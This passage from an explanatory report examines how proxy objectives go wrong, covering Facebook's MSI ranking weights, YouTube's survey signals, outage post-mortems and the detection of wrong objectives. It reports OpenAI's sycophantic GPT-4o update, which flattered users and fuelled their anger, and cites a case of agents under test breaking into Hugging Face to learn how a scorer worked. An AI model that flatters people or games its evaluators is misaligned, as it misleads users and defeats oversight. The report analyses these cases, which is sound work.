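YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts only the time viewers spend on videos they rate four or five stars, which it calls *valued watch time*. Most viewers never fill in a survey, so the company trained a model to predict how they would have answered. It keeps some real answers out of the training data to check the predictions.

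That check shows how well the model predicts ratings, and its predictions may be weak. One unnamed platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers. Weak predictions can still be useful when a platform has many posts to choose from. If predictions and answers both followed bell curves, the top 1% of posts by predicted rating would have actual ratings about half a standard deviation above average.

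Even an accurate survey of viewers' satisfaction would not be enough to decide what YouTube should recommend because, as Goodrow points out, somebody may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, YouTube therefore also uses human ratings of quality, which can take priority over clicks, watch time and surveys.

The company measured how one such restriction affected watch time. In 2015 it began ranking sensational, tabloid-style videos lower in its recommendations. After three weeks, watch time was 0.5% lower, but after three months it had recovered and overtaken that of a comparison group, according to Cunningham and colleagues. They describe the reverse pattern at Facebook, which removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these people were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were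 less active than other users. In both cases, the worse version would have looked better in a launch test of one or two weeks.

Outsiders still disagree about how much the surveys matter. The Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns on internet issues, argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of well-being. According to Search Engine Journal, a YouTube representative said in 2025 that satisfaction is used in addition to click-through rate and watch time. That description fits both accounts, because YouTube does not publish the weight of each signal and Goodrow says the weights vary between viewers.

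### How Facebook chose its weights

Facebook also replaced its objective because the old one seemed bad for users, but the new one caused years of argument inside the company. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), describes two reasons for the change. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. Inside the company, staff also worried that people might eventually leave, because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017.

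The new objective, *meaningful social interactions* (MSI), gave points to each kind of response that a post received. Facebook's staff had just over a month to decide on the points, according to Metz's CNN report *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. The staff surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also used the results of experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments to predict how much more people would post.

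Facebook gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5 points, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare 30 points. A comment counted as significant if it contained at least five distinct words or similar units. Facebook then multiplied the total by 0.5 if the people belonged to the same group, or by 0.3 if they were strangers.

Here is how two invented posts would have scored, assuming that interactions between friends counted in full.

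| | Points each | Photo of a new baby, among friends | Article that starts a quarrel, in a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 60 likes: 60 points | 10 likes: 10 points |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 10 "love": 50 points | 20 "angry": 100 points |
| Significant comments | 30 | 4 comments: 120 points | 20 comments: 600 points |
| Multiplier | | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 230 | 355 |

The article that people quarrel over still scores higher, even though Facebook halves its score. Most of its points come from comments, so it would still have 305 points if angry reactions counted for nothing. The real ranking used predictions of such responses, along with thousands of other signals.

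The survey was a poor basis for ranking articles of this kind. People may value a friend's comment on their personal news without valuing a stranger's argument under somebody else's article. Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society noted that Facebook's document did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. The survey also found that many users cared little about having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with enough text could earn 30 points.

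Facebook told CNN that MSI drew on a significant amount of research and that it had tested three strengths of the new scale on some users before launch. It also said that the change was not radical, because its ranking had already considered likes, comments and shares.

### What Facebook's researchers reported

The change mostly worked by the company's own measures. Hagey and Horwitz report that comments fell more slowly and that the number of daily users mostly improved. People also found posts from close connections more meaningful and trustworthy.

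The first sign of trouble came in the summer of 2018, when repeated surveys found that many users thought their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained that Facebook was rewarding his company's most divisive posts. One post, about things white people say, had drawn 16,000 comments, many criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had an interest in the matter, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year. But in November a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative, and found the same for 13 other publishers. The topics might explain this, since a controversial subject can attract both clicks and angry comments.

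By April 2019, other Facebook researchers had heard from political parties in several countries. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks got the most engagement. These are the parties' own explanations, and it is easier for them to blame Facebook than to admit they chose to be more negative. Still, they describe a case of adversarial Goodhart. A short test on a sample of users would probably have missed it, as with the padded videos.

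MSI also became less useful to Facebook itself. In April 2018 staff found that it was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September they had added more video to the strategy in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI no longer got people to visit more often.

### Which weights Facebook cut

Facebook's data scientists found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares. They focused on a part of the formula called *downstream MSI*, which promoted posts likely to draw comments or shares as they passed along a chain of reshares. In early tests on political and health posts, reducing its influence cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

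Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other kinds of post. According to her April 2020 memo, he was willing to test it but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI was already part of the ranking formula and product managers' goals. Zuckerberg's condition also made it a launch test, so a correction to MSI could launch only if it barely reduced MSI.

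The change covered only political and health posts. An undated internal Facebook plan proposed applying it to all posts in countries at high risk of violence, because the software that identified political posts missed many of them there.

The dispute over emoji reactions took longer. In the Washington Post report *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) trace it through internal documents.

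| Date | Weight of an emoji reaction, in likes |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 for every reaction |
| 2018 | 4 for every reaction |
| 2020 | 1.5 for every reaction |
| September 2020 | 0 for "angry", 2 for "love" and "sad" |

A staff member warned early on that favouring controversial posts might encourage spam and clickbait. In 2019 data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and "toxic" posts, but managers rejected a proposal that year to give different emotions different weights. One employee defended anger as a core human emotion, and another said that posts that provoke it might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. Before setting the weight of angry reactions to zero in 2020, staff asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend publicly.

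After the change, users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not change. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there was no trade-off, but they do not give the size of the improvement, and Facebook changed other weights at about the same time. For instance, it stopped counting single-character comments.

The lack of effect on activity is unsurprising. In 2020 people clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times, so even at five points each, angry reactions would have added only about 3% as many points as likes. Angry reactions could still make a large difference to the few posts that attracted most of them. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticises the Post for emphasising anger when all five new reactions had started with the same weight. That is a fair point about Facebook's intentions,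 but equal weights can still promote angry posts.

One of Facebook's safeguards was also too weak for posts with very high ranking scores. When software classified a post as harmful, it could halve the post's score. An average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Even after halving, a score that high was enough to put a post at the top of the feed. Capping the scores would have fixed the safeguard without changing what the ranking rewarded.

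In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that for such sensitive topics the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

### Facebook's reply

Nick Clegg, Facebook's head of global affairs, responded publicly to the Journal's series in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (Clegg, 2021). He accused the newspaper of deliberate mischaracterisations and of attributing false motives to the company's leaders and staff. *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a longer defence that Facebook sent to employees as a memo, argues that American polarisation began rising decades before social media, and that polarisation has fallen in some other countries where many people use such services. It concedes that the 2018 change made people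 more likely to see posts by a relative or old classmate with extreme views.

Experiments during the 2020 election give the argument about polarisation some support, since removing reshared posts had no detectable effect on people's beliefs. But the claim in the internal research was narrower. A formula can promote divisive posts and encourage parties to write them without being the main cause of a country's divisions.

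A stronger defence is that the ranking as a whole may have been better than no ranking. Cunningham and colleagues report that when researchers switched people to a chronological feed in 2020, the share of untrustworthy content they saw on Facebook rose by 70%. But the ranking included quality measures as well as predicted engagement, so this result does not show that the engagement weights were harmless.

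Whether MSI failed depends partly on which of its two aims is considered. It slowed the decline in comments, which was the business aim. The surveys and the parties' complaints are evidence that it failed in its public aim of improving people's well-being, though they don't measure well-being directly. Once executives had seen the research, they were also choosing between the two aims when they kept the weights to protect engagement.

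### The flattering version of ChatGPT

OpenAI noticed a bad update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model and withdrew it within days. The update made the chatbot *sycophantic*, meaning that its replies were aimed too much at pleasing people. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how this happened.

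OpenAI trains such models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals that reflect, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also included changes to the use of memory and more recent data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

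OpenAI did not publish the weights, but here is a made-up example of how two changes that are harmless separately might do harm together. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. Training favours whichever answer has the higher weighted average.

| Weight of user feedback | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
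| 10%, before the update | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 17%, after either change alone | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 24%, after both changes | 0.73 | 0.75 |

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that each change may have contributed. Its account does not describe retraining the model without the new signal, which would have tested the explanation directly.

Before the launch, automated evaluations generally gave good results, and an A/B test suggested that the small number of users who tried the new model liked it. But OpenAI's A/B tests draw on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, as well as side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns. If people press thumbs-up for flattery, the same bias would affect the training and the test.

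Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were more about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Managers launched the model because its metrics were favourable, despite a few testers' unease. OpenAI now calls that the wrong decision.

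The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began a rollback, which took about 24 hours. The service had not stopped working, but the company could fix the problem the way many faulty software releases are fixed, by returning to an acceptable earlier version.

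OpenAI published a first explanation on 29 April after complaints about the chatbot's tone, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). According to the copy in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI did not disclose the testers' doubts until its longer account on 2 May.

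OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes. These promises cover how the company judges a model, but not whether thumbs-up feedback would remain a reward signal.

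In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) blames training on narrow measures for both sycophancy and the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents under test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. Acemoglu suspects that training a model for each new measure may distort its behaviour elsewhere, but says the models are too opaque for anyone to be sure.

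### How far to trust the documents

The Facebook documents have the advantage that employees wrote them for colleagues, often before anyone knew how an argument would end. But employees can be wrong, and may exaggerate a problem to win support for their project. Stepanov's memo also gives only her account of what Zuckerberg said.

The collection is incomplete as well. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues report in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, shared more than 1,300 documents. Her lawyers gave them to Congress, along with disclosures to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. Those disclosures are allegations, not findings by the regulator. Gizmodo, a technology news site, later published redacted versions of many of the documents. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin explain in *Here's What the Facebook Papers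 Say About the Ranking Algorithms* that the site held back two parts of a series on MSI because they contained sensitive information. The Journalist's Resource reports that researchers can also search a Harvard archive of more than 800 documents.

Reporters who used the leak did not always agree. Metz reports 15 points for replying to an event invitation, while Hagey and Horwitz list 5 points for a reply and 30 for an RSVP. Hagey and Horwitz also report that time spent on Facebook fell after the 2018 change, whereas Metz cites a November 2019 note that people spent more time looking at their News Feeds. Both may be right, because time on the feed can rise while time on the whole platform falls. Both reports give the same main weights, for likes, reactions and long comments.

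Companies' published accounts have the opposite weakness, since the company chooses what to disclose. Admissions that make the company look bad, such as OpenAI's statement that it launched the update despite its testers' doubts, are easier to believe than favourable claims. For example, Goodrow says that flat-Earth videos get fewer views on average than round-Earth videos. But YouTube moves flat-Earth videos down in its recommendations, so the comparison does not show how popular they would be otherwise.

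The programmer and blogger Simon Willison criticised OpenAI's first explanation as thin. Willison (2025) welcomed the second and compared it to a good post-mortem of an outage. It is similarly detailed, but outsiders can check an account of an outage more easily. Any user can confirm when ChatGPT stopped responding, but testing whether the thumbs-up signal caused the flattery would require retraining the model without it, which only OpenAI can do.

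## Incident records: how outages and wrong objectives are detected

Outages usually leave better records than wrong objectives, because companies measure their online services continuously. They track *latency* (the time a service takes to answer a request), *error rate* (the share of requests that fail), *traffic* (the number of requests that arrive) and *load* (how much of the machines' capacity the requests use). Monitoring software alerts an engineer when any of these figures crosses a set threshold.

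*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a Microsoft alert that goes off when more than 4% of a service's calls to other services fail within an hour. The alert listed the failures by type, including an expired security key, so engineers could tell immediately what to fix.

These four measurements don't depend on whether the service gives good answers. Suppose the meal firm's server crashes one evening, and on another the engineers switch the dispatcher from even-handed to near-first.

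| Measurement | Evening of the crash | First evening of near-first |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | Requests time out | Normal |
| Error rate | Nearly 100% | Normal |
| Traffic | Orders stop | Normal |
| Load | Falls to almost nothing | Normal |
| Average delivery time | No deliveries to average | Improves from 26.6 to 26.0 minutes |

Traffic might fall later as people on the estate stop ordering, but if two of the ten households stopped, an evening's total would drop only from about 100 orders to 98. When customers order independently, chance alone typically moves the total by about ten.

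### Two outages in late 2025

Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for many websites. One of its filters uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, and every few minutes the company sends out a new list of the traits the model uses. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled this list with duplicates (Cloudflare, 2025). The list exceeded a fixed limit in the software that handles traffic, and the software crashed.

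Customers' sites began returning errors at 11:28 UTC, according to Cloudflare's timeline, although the opening of the same account gives 11:20. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, and engineers began investigating a minute later. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services from outside, recorded failures from about 11:30.

Finding the cause took longer because the errors came and went. Cloudflare was updating its database machines gradually, so for a while each new list could be good or bad. The engineers first suspected an attack, especially when the company's status page, which runs on separate equipment, happened to go down too. By 13:37 they were confident that the list was the trigger. They replaced it with an earlier version, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06.

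A month earlier, Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, had a longer outage. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to two copies of a program that updates the internet address of a database service. One copy, which was running unusually slowly, replaced a new set of address records with an old one. The other copy deleted that set while clearing out old records, which left the database service with no address.

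New connections to the database began to fail at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October. Engineers identified the source by 12:38 am and restored the records by 2:25 am. Other services had built up backlogs, so AWS dates the end of the event to 2:20 pm on 20 October. Some customers' data warehouses remained unavailable until the early morning of 21 October.

A second problem that morning took longer to detect. AWS runs automatic health checks on its *load balancers*, which spread requests across machines, and removes any machine that fails. From 5:30 am, healthy machines failed these checks because their network settings had not yet arrived, so the safeguard took them out of service. Monitoring detected this at 6:52 am, and engineers turned off the automatic removal at 9:36 am.

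Engineers at both companies could easily tell whether a repair had worked, because the error rate returned to its earlier level.

### Gray failure

During the Cloudflare fault, customers on an older version of the traffic software received no error messages, but the model gave every request a bot score of zero. Any site that used the scores to block bots would have turned away many genuine visitors.

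Engineers call it a *gray failure* when users experience trouble that the monitors don't detect. Wrong answers from a service can be harder to guard against than no answer. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. During the outage the system responded with invalid answers, so the bypass did not start and the site locked out legitimate customers.

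Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a longer episode of this kind in 2025. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes a decline in the quality of Claude's answers to three overlapping bugs. The first, on 5 August, sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model.

On 25 August, a wrong setting began putting occasional Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. At about the same time, new code exposed an old compiler defect that sometimes made the model skip the most probable next word. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden this defect until engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

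Users began to complain in early August, but at first Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests across servers made the first bug much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Complaints jumped, but the company did not immediately connect the increase with the change.

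Anthropic's tests missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a model that corrects its own error while writing a program can still pass a test of the finished program. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The bugs had different symptoms on different hardware, so some users had persistent trouble while others had none.

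Engineers reversed the faulty setting on 2 September and corrected the first bug on 4 September. They removed the code that had exposed the compiler defect in stages, between 4 and 12 September. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on the company's status page, declared the incident resolved on 17 September. The correction for the first bug reached the last of Anthropic's cloud partners by 18 September.

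The table measures each time from the first known harm to customers.

| Fault | Detection | Diagnosis | Main repair | Full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's oversized list | 3 minutes | 2 hours 9 minutes | 3 hours 2 minutes | 5 hours 38 minutes |
| AWS's missing address | Exact time not stated | 50 minutes | 2 hours 37 minutes | 14 hours 32 minutes for the whole event |
| AWS's load balancers | 1 hour 22 minutes | Not stated | 4 hours 6 minutes | 8 hours 39 minutes |
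| Claude's first bug | About three weeks | Not stated | 30 days | Up to 44 days |

Claude's bugs were infrastructure faults by the as-specified test, even though the first went uncorrected for a month. Anthropic's standard was that answers should be of the same quality whichever hardware produced them. Once engineers found a server that fell short, they knew what a repair had to achieve.

### Similar complaints, different causes

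A second episode, in spring 2026, involved deliberate decisions as well as a bug. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about Claude Code (the company's programming assistant) and related products to three changes.

| Change | Aim | What went wrong | Time until reversal or repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March: the model reasoned less by default | Shorter waits | Users found it less intelligent | 34 days |
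| 26 March: the software cleared old reasoning after an hour without activity | Cheaper and faster resumption | A bug cleared it on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful | 15 days |
| 16 April: a new instruction limited the length of messages | Shorter answers | Coding quality fell | 4 days |

Only the second change contained a bug. The first shortened waits by reducing reasoning, as intended. Reducing reasoning further would have shortened the waits again and probably made the answers worse. If waiting time was the objective, the first change was a proxy optimisation failure by both tests, though a mild one, because Anthropic's evaluations had already shown slightly lower intelligence and the company judged the loss acceptable.

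The limit on message length had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found the problem only when it removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Users could not have known from the answers whether a bug or a deliberate decision was responsible. Anthropic could fix the bug once it had found it, but it reversed the first change, which was deliberate, only after users said they would rather wait longer for better answers.

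In both episodes, users noticed the problem before the company's tests detected it, probably because many of them remembered better answers. People harmed by a wrong objective may have nothing to compare their results with. A patient whom the American risk score ranked too low had no earlier, fairer ranking to remember and could not see the records of equally ill patients.

### Studies of many incidents

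Published post-mortems may describe unusual cases, so researchers also study large numbers of incidents. For example, *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) compiles data on outages and recovery at eight language-model services from three providers.

ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports a cruder count by the analytics firm Ookla, based on data from Downdetector, a site where people report problems with online services. Days of major disruption across four major AI apps rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. A day counts if a service gets more than ten times its median number of daily reports. This rule suits crashes, but a service that got slightly worse every week might never reach that threshold.

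Researchers inside a company can examine how each incident was detected. Chen and colleagues studied Microsoft's generative-AI cloud services between June 2020 and February 2024. Customers, engineers and other people reported 38.3% of the incidents, and automated monitors detected the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported 13.7%. False alarms made up 11.0% of the incidents reported by monitors on the generative-AI services, compared with 3.8% on the other services.

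Chen and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Nearly half the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from ones built for other kinds of service. Such monitors may not detect what the researchers call *invalid inference*, in which a model runs without an error but returns bad output. Invalid inference made up 14.5% of the high-severity incidents they examined in depth, and users often had to report it. It can still have an ordinary cause, such as a faulty processor that makes the model produce gibberish.

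The AI incidents also took longer to deal with, averaging 1.12 units of time against 0.65 for other services. (Microsoft does not disclose the length of a unit.) Engineers resolved 15.2% of the high-severity AI incidents by rollback and only 7.6% by changing code. In another 19.7%, the service recovered without intervention. A service with a wrong objective will not recover this way, because it is already in the state its designers specified.

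*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers 156 high-severity incidents that occurred between April and June 2025 on a large platform that runs AI models. Monitors detected about 74% of them. This is a higher share than in the earlier study, but it does not show that monitoring improved, because the earlier detection figures also included less serious incidents. In 115 of the 156 incidents, the service returned a general server error, which software can count without judging the content of an answer.

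### Silent faults and proxy failure

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) counts a failure as silent if people discover it only through an audit, complaint or manual review weeks or months later. By this definition, 53% of 36 public incidents were silent. The abstract refers to 50 real incidents, but according to the full paper, some of the 50 are synthetic composites.

The 53% is a weak estimate of how common silent failures are. With only 36 cases, the margin of sampling error is about 16 percentage points either way. Bajaj also drew the cases from sources such as court documents, regulatory filings and published post-mortems, so incidents that never reached a court, a regulator or the public were unlikely to be included.

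The figure is also not a count of wrong objectives. Bajaj's opening examples are a lawyer's brief that cited six court cases invented by ChatGPT, an airline chatbot that described a refund policy that did not exist, and the British Post Office's Horizon system. Horizon's false discrepancies led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran post offices. Bajaj calls it an AI failure, although it was accounting software. In all three examples the output was false, and more accurate output would have prevented the harm.

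Bajaj distinguishes two reasons for missing a failure. Blindness is *incidental* when the available data could reveal the failure but nobody has set up the check, and *structural* when no available measurement could reveal it. The meal firm could fix its incidental blindness by checking the longest wait, but no check of its logs would show whether the food was hot.

Comparing code with a specification can reveal a fault that routine measurements miss. Bajaj describes a bug in a widely used library for training language models. The underlying calculation was wrong, but the usual measure of training progress looked healthy. A contributor found the bug by comparing the code with a published specification. This comparison would not reveal a wrong objective, because the code would match the specification.

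*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes silent faults and proxy failure side by side. It lists seven kinds of failure that Pandey observed in systems handling about a billion events a day. Three show the difference most clearly.

| What happened | What looked normal | What got worse | Would working components with enough capacity prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A source of customer profiles kept timing out, so the system used old or default values | System logs showed no failures | More wrong approvals for one kind of request | Yes |
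| Under heavy load, the system skipped some of its data to answer within 100 to 150 milliseconds | Latency and error rate | Decisions became generic and sometimes wrong | Yes |
| A ranking system optimised for clicks and other quick interactions | Clicks rose, and accuracy and infrastructure measurements stayed healthy | The quality of visits, retention and trust | No |

The second case partly involves objectives, because the designers had decided that a late answer was worse than one based on incomplete data. But extra servers would have let that system meet its time limit without skipping data, whereas they would only have helped the ranking system find clickable items faster.

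Engineers could find the first two problems by checking whether slow responses coincided with worse decisions. The ranking system had no slow or broken component to investigate. People took several weeks to discover its problem, through a fall in retention, internal reviews, audits of what it was showing, and an analysis which found that items with many clicks did not have high long-term value. Pandey points out that different teams often hold the short-term and long-term measurements, and that the long-term ones are collected less often.

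In another of Pandey's cases, a recommender showed increasingly repetitive content while its accuracy scores held steady, and the problem took one to two weeks to detect. An error in matching clients to records, which later steps accepted as correct, took several days to detect.

These times come from one practitioner's uncontrolled account of systems whose names and data are not public. Pandey's experiments, which use synthetic data, do not test these times, and none directly simulates a system drifting from its purpose. In the experiment on repetitive content, accuracy stays between 0.86 and 0.88 because Pandey set it that way, but Bajaj cites the result as empirical evidence. The two papers are also not fully independent, because Pandey labelled incidents to check the consistency of Bajaj's classification.

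### How records classify causes

The categories that researchers use also make wrong objectives hard to count.

| Study | Categories of cause |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, high-severity incidents | Infrastructure 27.2%, configuration 24.5%, code bugs 21.5%, customers' use of the service 14.1%, operating errors 12.7% |
| Ranganathan and colleagues, 156 incidents | Software that runs the model about 60%, infrastructure about 20%, model configuration and operations about 20% together |
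| Bajaj, 36 public incidents plus synthetic ones | Model drift, infrastructure, integration, evaluation, safety and compliance, operations |

None of these schemes has a separate category for a system that did well on the wrong measure. The OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users would match the symptom Chen and colleagues call invalid inference, but an analyst would have trouble choosing among their five causes. Classifying the cause as a configuration issue would hide the possible role of thumbs-up ratings as a training signal.

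The rules for choosing incidents can also exclude wrong objectives. Chen and colleagues excluded any incident that was still active, and their detailed analysis included only those with a written explanation of the cause. If a company knows an objective is wrong but keeps using it, the problem is still active and so is excluded. If nobody has recognised the problem, there is no incident report to include.

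Ranganathan and colleagues assigned one cause to each incident, choosing the one mentioned earliest in the incident summary if several had contributed. This makes classification consistent, but summaries may well begin with whatever set off the alarm. If a server crashed because a recommender had filled it with requests for ever longer videos, they might have classified the incident only as a lack of capacity.

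Public databases can include a wider range of harm. Bajaj describes the AI Incident Database, which has more than 600 incidents, as the most comprehensive public collection. The AIAAIC repository, Bajaj says, provides more regulatory context, but neither has a structured classification that includes how detectable each failure was. It is therefore hard to tell from their entries whether wrong objectives take longer to discover than faults.

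Both databases probably also understate wrong objectives because a harm must become public before anyone can add it, and classifying its cause may require internal documents. Reporters could describe divisive posts on Facebook from the outside, but they needed leaked files to learn how many points the company gave to comments and reactions. A harm that builds up gradually also has no obvious date, and it may appear as a single entry even if it affected millions of people over several years.

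Outages set off alarms and disrupt many people at once, while the harm from a wrong objective may look like ordinary bad luck to each person affected. The number of entries in an incident database is therefore poor evidence of which is more common.

### How much data detection requires

Even a company that measures the right outcome may need a very large amount of data to detect a wrong objective. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for the number of observations needed in each of two groups:

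n = 16 × variance / difference²

The difference is the size of the change someone wants to detect. The 16 comes from two common conventions, a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size. On a bell curve, these correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, and 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 16. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p).

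Suppose a fault raises a service's error rate from 0.1% to 5%. The difference is 0.049 and the variance at the midpoint of the two rates is about 0.025, so the formula gives about 165 requests. A service that handles 1,000 requests a second receives that many in a sixth of a second.

Real monitors need to be stricter, because running such a test every minute at the 5% level would raise about 72 false alarms a day. Reducing the chance of a false alarm to one in a million increases the requirement to about 680 requests, which still takes less than a second. The formula is only approximate when errors are this rare, and requests that fail together provide less information than independent ones, but a busy service can easily collect more requests.

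Now suppose a wrong objective lowers monthly retention, the share of users who are still active after a month, from 60% to 59.7%. The variance is about 0.24, so detecting this difference of 0.003 requires about 427,000 users in each group. It also takes a month, however many users the service has.

The company must also measure retention and keep a comparison group on the old objective. If it switched every user at once, it could compare this month only with earlier ones. A 0.3 percentage point fall in retention might then come from a school holiday or a competitor's new product, and measuring more users would not rule out either explanation.

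The harm is easier to detect if someone knows which users to check. Suppose the whole fall comes from a tenth of the users, whose retention drops from 60% to 57%. The difference among them is ten times larger than the overall difference, so each group needs only about 4,300 of them. A company could expect to find that many among 43,000 users, a tenth of the number it would need if it looked only at the overall average.

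The meal firm gets only ten orders an evening from the estate, which is too few for either comparison. It would learn more by phoning those households and asking when their dinner arrived.

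## Remedies: why repair means changing the objective

Suppose the meal firm phones the estate and learns that dinner takes 80 minutes to arrive. Its engineers know several standard ways to repair a service, but these all return a system to doing what its builders specified, and the dispatcher is already doing that.

### Standard repairs for an outage

| Repair | Why it works on a fault | What it does to a wrong objective |
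|---|---|---|
| Restart the program | Clears corrupted memory or a stuck process | The program loads the same objective and carries on |
| Failover: switch to a standby machine | The standby does not have the broken part | The standby runs the same program |
| Redundancy: run several copies at once | The copies seldom break at the same moment | Every copy makes the same choice |
| Add computing capacity | Ends overload and delays | The program may find policies that score better and do more harm |
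| Rollback to an earlier version | Removes the change that caused the fault | Helps only if the earlier version had a better objective |

Suppose the firm runs three copies of the dispatcher and follows the majority. If one copy has a faulty memory chip, the other two outvote it. But if all three minimise the average delivery time, they all put the estate last. Having three separate teams write the copies would protect against mistakes in the code. But the teams would still work from the same specification, so agreement between the copies would be no evidence that the average was the right thing to minimise.

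Extra couriers would help the estate more than extra computers would, but less than one might expect. A courier can serve several households near the kitchen in the time it takes to reach the estate and return. A program that minimises the average would therefore send the new couriers to the nearby streets first, and to the estate only when little work was left nearby.

OpenAI could fix the flattering version of GPT-4o with a rollback because the previous version was acceptable. Often no earlier version is. YouTube could have gone back from watch time to views, but that would have rewarded misleading titles again. A rollback also restores only the software. When researchers switched off X's algorithmic feed for people who had tried it, some kept following the activists it had shown them.

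### Replacing the target

The most direct repair is to give the system a different quantity to raise or predict. In the American health-care audit, changing the label from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, even though the data and training method stayed the same. The meal firm could maximise the share of all orders, including refused ones, that arrive within the hour. The even-handed policy would then score 100% and the other two 90%.

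The calculation takes little computing power, but a company needs records of the new outcome for enough people, and it must test the system again. It may also have to accept a worse result on the old measure, as YouTube did when views fell by 20%.

### Guardrail metrics and a launch rule

A company can also keep its objective and add measures that a change must not worsen. Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues explain in *A Dirty Dozen* (2017) that most teams at Microsoft compute hundreds of metrics for each experiment but use only a handful to decide whether to launch. Guardrail metrics are those the company does not want to harm significantly, though they are not clear signs that a feature has succeeded. On a website, page load time is usually one of them. Almost any new feature slows the page slightly, so Microsoft expects small increases but generally does not allow large ones.

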